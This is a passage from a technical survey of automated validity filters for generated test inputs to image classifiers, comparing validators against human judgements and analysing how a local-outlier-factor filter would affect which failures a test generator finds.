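DeepNaqqal comes first on all three datasets. Its lead over DeepSVDD on SVHN is 6.7 percentage points, although the paper's text gives it as up to 0.8%. Pretraining accounts for much of the SVHN result. A version built on the small network under test reached only 76.9% on SVHN, but 97.2% on MNIST.

The MNIST and SVHN labels come from the earlier study, so accepting every input would again agree with people about 96% of the time on MNIST and 81% on SVHN. All six competing validators agree less often than that on both data sets. DeepNaqqal agrees more often, but on MNIST the difference is only about three digits. The test set has roughly 143 digits, about six of them invalid, so accepting everything makes about six mistakes and DeepNaqqal makes about three. The paper reports only overall agreement, not how many invalid inputs each validator caught.

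DeepNaqqal's advantage shrinks further when it is trained on all generators but one and tested on the one left out. Its agreement with people then averaged 96.0% on MNIST, 81.9% on SVHN and 92.9% on ImageNet. Accepting every input would score within about a point of the first two figures, and DAIV did slightly better on ImageNet, with 93.9%. On SVHN, agreement varied widely by generator. DeepNaqqal agreed with people on 87% of DeepXplore's images, of which 76% were valid, so it must have rejected some invalid ones. It agreed on only 85% of DLFuzz's images, of which 96% were valid, so it must also have rejected some valid tests.

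DeepNaqqal does much better when it has seen examples from the generator. Trained and tested on one generator at a time, it averaged 90.0% agreement on SVHN, against 79.3% for DeepSVDD. With DeepJanus's outlines it reached 94.4%, while DAIV and SelfOracle stayed below 40%. Cutting the training set to a tenth reduced agreement by only 1.4 points on MNIST, 3.3 on SVHN and 2.8 on ImageNet. A developer who plans to use one generator for a long time could reasonably label a sample of its output and train a validator on that.

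People judged all of DLFuzz's slightly noisy MNIST digits valid, but among the multimodal models, GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of them and GPT-4o 47%. The models did worse when given labelled examples, because they repeated the examples' labels whatever the image showed. The newest of these models dates from November 2025, and later ones may well do better.

### Comparing the image with its seed

A filter fitted to training samples does not use the seed image, which is often the best evidence of what a generated image should show. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes HiL-TV, a validator that compares the seed image with the generated image. It calculates 13 measures for each pair, some comparing pixels or colour histograms and others comparing features from pretrained networks. A conventional classifier, such as a random forest,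 learns from labelled pairs which combinations of measures indicate a valid change.

HiL-TV uses active learning, in which people label only the cases that a program cannot classify confidently. It accepts the classifier's label for a pair if the classifier's confidence exceeds a chosen level. When no such pairs remain, a person labels a small random batch of the rest, and HiL-TV retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

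One of the two test collections came from a company that inspects power lines. The company used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to its photographs from South Korea, to find out whether its fault detector would work in Canada. The other collection consisted of CIFAR-10 photographs with changes such as frost or altered contrast. A changed CIFAR-10 photograph counted as valid if people still gave the same answer when asked whether it showed a car, so this part of the study measured label preservation.

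On the power-line images, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, people had to label 48.8% of the pairs for 96% accuracy and 82.1% for 99%. These accuracies include the pairs that people labelled, which always counted as correct. If all the mistakes are on the remaining pairs, HiL-TV's error rate there is about 5% for the power lines and 8% for CIFAR-10 at the 96% level. In a comparison with equal amounts of labelling, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy. Combining several measures gained 15 percentage points over a validator based on reconstruction error, and active learning added another 7.5.

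Ghobari and colleagues also calculated how strongly each measure correlates with human verdicts, and found that no single measure worked well on both the power-line images and CIFAR-10. Reconstruction error, the measure behind DAIV and SelfOracle, was almost useless on both, with correlations of 0.02 on the power-line images and −0.09 on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect that their autoencoder was unsuited to the power-line images, since they used the same design for both collections. The similarity between the features of the original and the altered image had a correlation of 0.78 on the power-line images but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

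Cruder comparisons with the seed are already common. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, automated checks in this field include measuring how similar a generated input is to its seed, and many studies just print sample images to show that they look natural.

A developer can also check directly whether an image still matches its label. *SafeFix* (2025) describes a program that edits images to repair weaknesses in a classifier. The program keeps an edited image only if two vision-language models confirm that it has the intended attribute and still shows the object in the original label. Unlike DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepSVDD, this check tests whether the label is preserved, but its reliability depends on how accurately the models recognize what is in the image.

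### Valid pictures with the wrong label

Even a filter that matched human judgements of validity perfectly would pass many false failures. The best evidence comes from a benchmark in which Maryam and colleagues applied the same latent-space search to variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. They had 364 assessors say what each image showed, because automated validators check only whether an input fits the training distribution and miss changes of label.

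The search came in a version with small steps and one with steps ten times as large. With the larger steps, the three kinds of model together produced:

| Task | Misclassified images | Valid | Valid and label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 282 | 175 | 90 |
| SVHN | 244 | 78 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 195 | 88 | 46 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 186 | 167 | 78 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 197 | 179 | 122 |

Of the 1,104 misclassified images, 687 were valid and 363 were also label-preserving. A perfect validity filter would raise the share of true failures from 33% to 53%. The remaining 47% would be valid images that the generator had mislabelled. The benchmark counts an image as valid only if both assessors accepted it, so 687 is a conservative count.

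The search clamped the latent vectors to keep the images within the distribution, but the share of misclassified images that were true failures still varied greatly with the generative model. For CIFAR-10, 37 of the diffusion model's 87 misclassified images were true failures, compared with 5 of 69 for the adversarial network. On the simpler MNIST digits, the adversarial network had the higher share, 42 of 96 compared with 12 of 87 for the diffusion model.

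Staying closer to the centre of the learned distribution seems to improve validity up to a point. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tested truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards the average. Two assessors judged whether each image was a valid example of its intended class, which covers both validity and label preservation. For MNIST, 11 of 25 images passed without truncation, 20 passed at a truncation level of 0.6, and 17 passed at 0.5, the strictest level. The drop from 20 to 17 could easily be chance, but the improvement from 11 to 20 is some support for the idea behind premise 3.

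### What carries over to LOF

LOF uses only distances, so two inputs at the same distances from all the training samples get the same score whatever they show. The objection that statistical similarity is not the same as meaning therefore applies to LOF as much as to any other score of this kind. For example, a patchwork of familiar textures can pass if the representation encodes textures. Using a separate model for each class may catch a 5 that has become a 1, but it does not guard against such patchworks.

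These error rates do not apply to LOF, because they depend on how each validator works. For example, Maryam and colleagues attribute DeepSVDD's 68.4% error rate on ImageNet to its use of a single sphere, which cannot fit a class whose photographs form several separate clusters. LOF avoids this weakness because it compares an input with the nearest cluster.

Noisy digits may be another difference. Suppose that a generator makes the black background of an MNIST digit slightly grey, with a value of 0.1. For a pixel where a training image has the value $v$, the squared difference changes from $v^2$ to

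$$(0.1 - v)^2 = v^2 + 0.01 - 0.2v$$

so it grows by at most 0.01. Over all 784 pixels, the squared distance grows by at most 7.84. If a digit is normally 6 away from its neighbours, the new distance is at most $\sqrt{36 + 7.84} = 6.6$, and the LOF rises by about 10%. An LOF filter on pixels with a threshold of 1.5 would still accept the digit if its original score was close to 1. DAIV and SelfOracle often reject such digits.

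The same tolerance would let through many small changes that do ruin a digit, as the earlier calculation for altered seeds showed. DeepKNN's results are the most relevant guide to an LOF filter on network features, but LOF could do better or worse than they suggest, because DeepKNN applies one distance limit everywhere. It is therefore unknown how LOF would have scored the blurred road scenes.

### When people disagree or cannot tell

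A defender of statistical filters can argue that human judgement is not a reliable standard either. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors disagreed about whether 134 of the 500 house numbers and half of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures were valid. Riccio and Tonella discarded these images, so the agreement figures cover only the clearer cases. For the power lines, the labellers' agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ghobari and colleagues discarded about 13% of those images.

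People judged 100% of Sinvad's MNIST digits valid in one study and 52% in the other. The two studies tested different networks, started from different digits and offered slightly different answers to choose from, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the assessors had different standards. Such differences make it hard to tell how much a validity rate depends on the generator and how much on the study.

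Disagreement between assessors makes the human standard less precise, but it does little to explain the validators' errors in the tables above, which are on images where the assessors agreed on a verdict. If two people both read a digit as a 5 and DAIV rejects it, the ambiguity of other images doesn't explain that error.

Some judgements also need expertise. After two trained labellers removed obviously distorted power-line images, specialists at the company checked whether the alterations had preserved faults such as a cracked insulator. A crowdworker could not have done this reliably, because an altered image can look realistic but no longer show the fault that the detector should find.

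People may be unable to judge whether generated tabular data or sensor recordings are valid. For example, nobody can tell from 561 motion statistics whether a person could have moved that way. Researchers therefore tend to measure naturalness statistically. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) test classifiers for discrimination by generating pairs of records that differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, but receive different decisions. They criticize earlier programs for producing unrealistic cases, such as a loan to a 10-year-old.

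Their naturalness score compares a whole set of generated records with the original data. It averages how closely the distribution of each column matches and how closely the relationships between pairs of columns match, giving a value between 0 and 1. Their generator scored above 0.8 in every setting, and almost 20% better than its rivals on average. As a further check, they measured the average distance to the nearest neighbour.

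A good score for a set of records doesn't guarantee that any single record is valid. If 1% of the records are impossible and the rest match the original data perfectly, the match for each column falls by at most 0.01. LOF judges records one at a time, which is an advantage for a filter. But evaluating an LOF filter by distances to the nearest neighbours would be close to circular, because LOF is itself computed from such distances. The affinity score has much the same problem for ACE.

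A simple range check would reject the 10-year-old, and a specialist can review such a rule far more easily than a list of records. Rarity in the data is a poor substitute for such rules in fairness testing. Changing only the gender in a record may produce a combination that is rare in the training set, such as a woman in an occupation where nearly all recorded workers are men. LOF might reject her record as an outlier, although she could be a real applicant and the kind of person the test is meant to protect.

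## How filtering changes which failures are found

The fourth premise of the argument for filtering is that a filter keeps the failures that matter, even when the generator searches for inputs that pass it. A filter can remove genuine failures along with nonsensical inputs, and it can lead the search to different failures. Nobody appears to have tested this premise for LOF on a neural-network test generator. The relevant experiments used other detectors, so how far their results apply to LOF depends on how its formula differs from those detectors' formulas.

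### Rejecting finished inputs

The simplest arrangement lets the generator finish an input and then accepts or rejects it. DeepConcolic has worked this way from the start, though its first check was cruder than LOF. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a test input $t'$ is valid if some input $t$ with a known label satisfies

$$\lVert t - t' \rVert \le b$$

for a fixed distance $b$. This is a nearest-neighbour filter with $k = 1$ and the same limit everywhere.

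DeepConcolic's later LOF filter also runs after the search. Berthier and colleagues explain that most of DeepConcolic's solver-based search methods use linear programming, which can only handle linear constraints. LOF is not linear, because an input's neighbours change as it moves. These methods therefore have to check the score afterwards, which wastes an attempt whenever the filter rejects an input.

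Generators can waste many tests on invalid inputs. Dola and colleagues ran three generators on four networks for handwritten digits and four for house numbers, then used the variational autoencoder behind DAIV to classify the generated inputs as valid or invalid. On average, 42% were invalid. For the digit networks, DeepXplore's occlusion effect produced more than 90% invalid inputs, and its blackout effect less than 1%. DLFuzz produced between 36% and 46% invalid inputs for three of the digit networks and almost none for the fourth. All of DeepConcolic's inputs were classified as invalid, even though the program has its own distance check.

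The autoencoder made these classifications, whereas people judged all of DLFuzz's digits valid in Riccio and Tonella's study. When Dola and colleagues repeated the classification with PixelCNN++, the density model that Zhang and colleagues also tested, it classified all of DLFuzz's digits as invalid. A tester who filtered with PixelCNN++ would have discarded every failure that DLFuzz found on digits, probably including many where the digit was legible.

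The rejected inputs also affected coverage. In one test on a small digit network, 100 valid inputs from DeepXplore activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%. With DLFuzz, the valid inputs activated 46%, and adding invalid ones did not increase this. Across all networks, generators and coverage measures, the invalid inputs covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of cases. A generator that aims for high coverage can therefore increase it by producing inputs that the autoencoder rejects. Filtering removes this increase from the final figure but does not recover the time spent generating those inputs.

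### Steering the search with the score

The alternative is to put the score into the search itself. If $F(x)$ is the quantity that the generator minimises to find a failure, and $\tau$ is the filter's threshold, the generator could minimise

$$F(x) + \lambda \max(0,\ \text{LOF}(x) - \tau)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much an excessive score counts. If it is infinite, the penalty becomes a strict constraint, as in ACE's search for counterfactuals. A strict constraint keeps every step acceptable, but it can prevent the search from reaching a good input if every route there passes through rejected ones.

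Dola and colleagues tried a softer version with their autoencoder. They added its density estimate, multiplied by a weight, to the objective of DeepXplore, which then took up to 30 steps from each of 200 seeds. For comparison, they ran ordinary DeepXplore with the same autoencoder as a filter. The difference between the two therefore shows the effect of steering. Averages over three runs were:

| Network | Failures checked, filter only | Accepted, filter only | Failures checked, steered | Accepted, steered |
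|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-1 | 1,832 | 1 | 882 | 29 |
| Digits, LeNet-4 | 1,812 | 3 | 413 | 54 |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 1,587 | 3 | 200 | 56 |
| Digits, custom network | 375 | 29 | 52 | 52 |
| House numbers, four networks | 633 | 85 | 303 | 141 |

Steering produced 5.6 times as many accepted inputs for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per accepted input fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes, and coverage by accepted inputs stayed the same or rose. If the autoencoder is reliable, steering is clearly better than filtering afterwards. But the same autoencoder both steered the search and filtered the results. Some of the 29 inputs for LeNet-1 may be legible digits that plain DeepXplore would have missed, and others may be smudges to which the autoencoder wrongly assigns a high likelihood, but the counts don't distinguish between them.

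Truncation of latent vectors offers some evidence based on human judgement. Its formula is

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

where $w$ is the latent vector, $\bar{w}$ is the average one, and a smaller $\psi$ means stronger truncation. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, the number of human-approved failures per 100 seeds rose from 4.7 without truncation to 13.5 at $\psi = 0.5$ for CIFAR-10, and from 2.2 to 3.8 for MNIST. The approved images also became more alike. Their average perceptual difference fell from 0.42 to 0.34 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.19 to 0.14 for MNIST. The authors also tried an adaptive version that truncated each seed only as far as necessary. For MNIST it gave 9.3 approved failures per 100 seeds and the most varied images of all, but for CIFAR-10 it gave 5.1, hardly more than no truncation.

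*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the latent space to limit invalid inputs. Its program moves each seed towards examples of other classes, and the paper treats a changed prediction as worth examining, not as a definite error. That seems right, because moving a seed towards another class can change what the picture shows.

LOF would steer a search differently from a density estimate, as the earlier example with ten training points shows when $k = 2$. An input in the gap between the dense group (0 to 0.4) and the sparse group (10 to 14) scores 31.7 at 5.1, 17.6 at 5.2 and 3.1 at 5.8. The score drops suddenly each time a point from the sparse group replaces one from the dense group among the neighbours. Between 5.15 and 5.7 the score is constant, so a method that follows the slope gets no direction there. Past 5.7 it falls steadily, and the filter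 accepts the input at 8.5 if the threshold is 1.5.

A search that minimises LOF can therefore end up near the sparse group, where the filter also accepts more space. The accepted margins outside the dense group total 0.3, and those outside the sparse group total 3.0. In $m$ dimensions, a group with ten times the spacing has $10^m$ times as much accepted space around it. Dola and colleagues' density term pulls inputs towards common situations, whereas an LOF penalty may well push them towards the edges of less common ones. That could suit a tester interested in unusual situations, but many of the accepted failures would come from places where the filter has little data.

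### Failures before and after filtering

Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, counted what a filter removes. The generator applied eight kinds of change, such as rotations and colour shifts, to training images. The detector was Outlier Exposure, a classifier that has learned from additional foreign images to be unsure about them. Its threshold let 99% of in-distribution data pass. The search used either neuron coverage or a finer measure that divides each neuron's usual range into sections and counts those:

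| Data and coverage measure | Correctly classified inputs | Misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, neurons | 1,113 to 425 (−62%) | 24,646 to 10,983 (−55%) |
| CIFAR-10, sections | 59,255 to 58,932 (−1%) | 3,656 to 3,299 (−10%) |
| MNIST, neurons | 999 to 208 (−79%) | 12,332 to 10,757 (−13%) |
| MNIST, sections | 16,370 to 16,413 (+0.3%) | 2,395 to 2,210 (−8%) |

With neuron coverage, the filter removed a larger share of the correctly classified inputs than of the misclassified ones, so these counts are not evidence that being out of distribution caused the failures. Most of the removed inputs were failures, but so were more than 90% of all the inputs before filtering. The effect also depended heavily on the search. The same detector with the same threshold removed 55% of the CIFAR-10 failures with one search and 10% with the other. One count was slightly higher after filtering,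 so the "after" figures cannot all come from filtering a fixed set of inputs.

Berend then retrained the network with 10,000 failures and tested it on 2,000 others. Training on in-distribution failures made it 10.05% more accurate than training on failures chosen at random. Training only on out-of-distribution failures reduced accuracy by 54.62% on average. These results are a good argument for filtering the failures used in retraining, but weaker support for discarding out-of-distribution failures as tests, because the 2,000 test inputs were also generated failures and nobody judged whether they were valid.

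### Why a search finds the filter's mistakes

A test generator reports an input only if the network fails on it and the filter accepts it. A well-trained network classifies most ordinary, valid inputs correctly, so the generator does not report them. Many invalid inputs automatically count as failures, so the generator reports any that the filter wrongly accepts. These wrongly accepted inputs therefore make up a much larger share of the reported failures than of a random sample of inputs.

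The earlier example had 1,000 generated inputs, 300 of them invalid, and a filter that passed 40% of the invalid ones. Suppose that the search has found the filter's weak spots, so that 80% now pass:

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Accepted | 665 | 240 | 905 |

Of the 905 accepted inputs, 240 (27%) are invalid, barely below the original 30%. The filter still rejects only 5% of the valid inputs, so a developer who checked it on genuine data alone would notice nothing wrong. If the network fails on 10% of the valid inputs and 80% of the invalid ones, as before, 74% of the failures among the accepted inputs are invalid.

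Better networks make this problem worse. Suppose a filter passes only 4% of the invalid inputs, with the other figures unchanged. If the network fails on 10% of valid inputs, 13% of the accepted failures are invalid. If it fails on only one valid input in 1,000, the invalid share rises to 94% with the same filter, because there are so few genuine failures.

Repeated attempts add to the effect. If each variant of a smudge has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 variants passes is

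$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

In practice, variants resemble one another, so their chances of passing the filter are not independent. But a program that keeps accepted inputs and alters them again, as DeepConcolic does, also returns to regions where the filter has already accepted inputs.

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, measured how far a deliberate search can go. They used CIFAR-10 photographs as genuine data and house numbers as foreign inputs, and searched for house numbers with the lowest outlier scores. The search only needed to see the scores. It drew settings $z$ for an image generator $g$ with probability proportional to

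$$e^{-f(g(z))/T}$$

where $f$ is the detector's score and $T$ controls how strongly the search prefers low scores. In one version $g$ moved, rotated or resized an existing image. Another changed its colours, and a third was a generative adversarial network that drew new house numbers. The AUROC of four of the detectors was:

| Detector | Ordinary house numbers | Moved or resized | Recoloured | Newly drawn |
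|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| SSD | 98.9% | 63.1% | 93.6% | 47.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

SSD and CSI both measure distances in features that a network learned without labels. The four detectors perform almost identically on ordinary house numbers. After the search, the Mahalanobis distance ranked most of the newly drawn house numbers as more ordinary than real CIFAR-10 photographs, while CSI still classified most of them as foreign. Outlier Exposure, the detector that Berend used, fell to 62%.

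LOF was not among the 14 detectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would behave more like the Mahalanobis distance or CSI. The experiment is also harder on detectors than most testing is. Yoon and colleagues searched only for inputs that would fool the detector, whereas a generator with a filter at the end searches for inputs that make the network fail, without using the detector's score. A generator with an LOF penalty is closer to their search because it uses the score while generating inputs.

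A search can also benefit from flaws in the image generator. Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with GIFTbench, the diffusion version of Maryam and colleagues' latent-space search, and with Mimicry, which blends the latent vectors of two images. Every ImageNet test image from HyNeA and GIFTbench made the network under test change its answer, but people judged that the original label still applied in only 79% of cases for HyNeA, 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. The GIFTbench figure is very rough because it comes from only four images. Weissl and colleagues report that in the driving scenes, GIFTbench mostly degraded the images until they were too far out of distribution for the network to work reliably.

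GIFTbench repeatedly adds noise to latent codes, which can leave a diffusion model generating images from codes unlike those it was trained on. The model usually starts from independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. If there are 16,384 of them, the length of the whole code is nearly always between 126 and 130. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 ten times raises the length to about 134, far outside that range. Clamping each number to its usual range does not prevent this, because nearly every number is already within its range.

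The search can find such codes without looking for them, because it keeps whatever makes the network fail. None of the three generators used an LOF filter, so the study shows how a search can settle on bad images but not which of them LOF would accept. In a comparison of pizza and teddy bear images, those from GIFTbench and Mimicry were generally further from genuine photographs in the features of a separate network, so a filter on such features might have caught some of them.

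### Rare inputs with few neighbours

The opposite danger is that the filter discards genuine failures in rare situations. LOF is generous around a sparse group of training samples, but only if the group is large enough. Suppose that a rare situation produces values around 4.1 and that the ten training points also include a few examples of it. With $k = 2$, a new genuine input at 4.15 and an invalid one at 3 get these scores:

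| Training examples of the rare situation | LOF of the genuine input, 4.15 | LOF of the invalid input, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| 4 and 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4, 4.1 and 4.2 | 0.88 | 6.1 |

With one example of the rare situation in the reference set, the filter rejects both inputs and ranks the genuine one as the greater outlier. With two, it accepts both. It separates them only when there are three examples, one more than $k$. At the usual setting of $k = 20$, the reference set therefore needs about 21 examples of a rare situation before the filter can judge inputs from it. That is 0.7% of a reference set of 3,000.

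A developer can check for this problem before generating anything. Seeds are genuine inputs, so if they are not in the reference set, the program can score them like any other new input. If a seed scores well above the threshold, the filter will reject most slight variations of it, including any that expose failures. The developer could exempt variations of such seeds from the filter and have people check the failures they cause, or collect more examples of the same situation.

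Some researchers think that these are the places where testing matters most. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, argue that a test set resembling the training data says little about how a network will handle the variety of the real world. They recommend tests near the boundaries between classes and in sparse regions of the network's activations. Their measure takes the average distance between the activations $s$ of the $n_i$ test inputs of class $i$ and the centre $c_i$ of that class's training samples:

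$$\text{LSCD}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{s} \lVert s - c_i \rVert$$

The overall measure of spread is the average over classes. For MNIST, it was 25.1 for the training images, 25.3 for the standard test images, and about 57 for misclassified images that a generator had made with changes such as fog, blur and altered contrast.

The experiments also included 129 networks with deliberate faults, such as wrong labels or a poor learning rate. Inputs with a higher dispersion exposed more disagreements between these networks and the original, with an average correlation of 0.87. Plain accuracy had an even stronger correlation with the disagreements, at −0.95, so this result is limited evidence for the value of sparse regions. Dispersion is also linked to failure by the way it is calculated. A 9 that the network takes for a typical 3 has a high dispersion because it lies far from the centre of the 9s.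 It may still have many 3s around it, in which case a single LOF model for all classes would accept it.

The evidence that the generated images were valid is also weak. SelfOracle accepted 99.56% of them, but its threshold was meant to reject only one genuine image in 10,000. In Riccio and Tonella's study, SelfOracle missed nearly all the invalid images except DeepJanus's outlines.

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, use such measures to guide the search itself. Their program keeps a changed image for further changes if it scores higher than the image it came from. With class dispersion as the measure, a higher score means the image is further from the centre of its class, which is nearly the reverse of what a novelty filter selects. They set no strict limit on distance from the seed, because fog or motion blur alters the whole picture. Retraining the networks on the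 failures raised their accuracy on other generated failures by 77.5 percentage points on average and lowered their accuracy on the original test sets by 0.37 points.

These gains seem to contradict Berend's finding that training on out-of-distribution failures does harm. But both studies measured success on generated failures, and a network may improve only on the kind of failure it was trained on. In *FuzzInsight*, the training and test images came from the same process. Neither result shows how the retrained networks would perform in real fog.

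The study also found that a generator can neglect rare situations even without a filter. TensorFuzz, an existing method of choosing seeds, found failures from only 7% of the available seeds, compared with 65% for DeepHunter and 78% for the study's own method. If a generator never selects the seeds for a rare situation, it produces no failures from them for a filter to remove.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, take the other side. They warn that a tester can waste the budget on failures that hardly ever occur in real operation. Their measure of overall robustness weights each small region $\eta$ of the input space by how often inputs fall there:

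$$R = \sum_{\eta} p(\eta)\, R(\eta)$$

where $R(\eta)$ is the share of inputs in the region that the network gets right. Suppose that the network is wrong on 1% of the inputs in a situation that makes up 20% of its use, and on half of the inputs in a situation that makes up 0.01%. The common situation causes 0.2% of all inputs to fail and the rare one 0.005%. Repairing the common one prevents 40 times as many failures.

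This argument is convincing if all failures do about the same harm. Otherwise, each term also needs a weight for harm, since hitting a horse on the motorway at night is far worse than misreading a house number. The frequencies are also uncertain, because the training data may contain fewer night scenes than the system will encounter in use. An LOF filter does not resolve the disagreement, because it does not show which failures are common. If the aim is to estimate ordinary reliability, choosing seeds by their frequency, as Huang and colleagues suggest, addresses the problem more directly.

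### Which types of failure remain

Huang and colleagues point out that generative models compress images and so tend to filter out changes to single pixels. An LOF filter on the compressed codes would then accept a noisy image because it could not detect the noise. An LOF filter on pixels would probably accept the noisy image too, as it would the digit with a slightly grey background.

The filter's effect on unusual combinations of ordinary features is harder to predict. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied detectors that draw boxes around the activations of the training data and accept anything inside a box. A box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, most of which must be empty when $d$ is large. An input in an empty corner has an ordinary value in every dimension, but no training sample combines values that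 way. The networks they tested were overconfident in such corners, and the researchers retrained the last layers to give low confidence there.

LOF uses distances to whole training samples, so it can reject a point in an empty corner that a box detector accepts, but only if the corner is far from the samples compared with their spacing. For example, the five training points (0.1, 2.9), (0.3, 2.6), (0.6, 2.3), (0.8, 2.8) and (0.9, 2.1), which are much like those in Cheng and colleagues' illustration, leave the lower left corner of their box empty. With $k = 2$, a new point there at (0.1, 2.1) is 0.54 from each of its two nearest neighbours, and the average reachability distance from those neighbours to their own nearest neighbours is 0.57. The new point's LOF is therefore 0.95, and the filter accepts it. If many more samples were packed along the line from (0.1, 2.9) to (0.9, 2.1), the corner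 would still be empty but the spacing would be smaller, and the filter would reject the point.

In the table's third column, "measured" means researchers tested LOF itself on this type of input, though not as a filter on a test generator. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the formula or from similar detectors. The results in the last column are all measured.

| Type of failure | Likely effect of an LOF filter | Basis for LOF | Results for other detectors |
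|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Mostly removed, depending on the representation | Measured: AUROC of 75% to 99% in Ouyang and colleagues' tests | Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 61% to 99.8% |
| Blurred scenes | May get through if the features keep the broad layout | Inferred | DeepKNN accepted 99 of 100 blurred road scenes |
| Small, harmless perturbations | Mostly kept if the seed has an ordinary score | Inferred | PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's digits in Dola and colleagues' study |
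| Small perturbations that ruin the image | Mostly get through | Inferred | No separate figures |
| Changed labels | Get through a single model for all classes; separate models may catch some | Inferred | DAIV and SelfOracle accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, few of which kept their label |
| Rare conditions with fewer than $k$ reference samples | Often lost | Inferred | No separate figures |
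| Unseen combinations of features | Removed if the gap is wide compared with the spacing of the samples, otherwise get through | Inferred | Box detectors accept empty corners inside a box, as Cheng and colleagues found |
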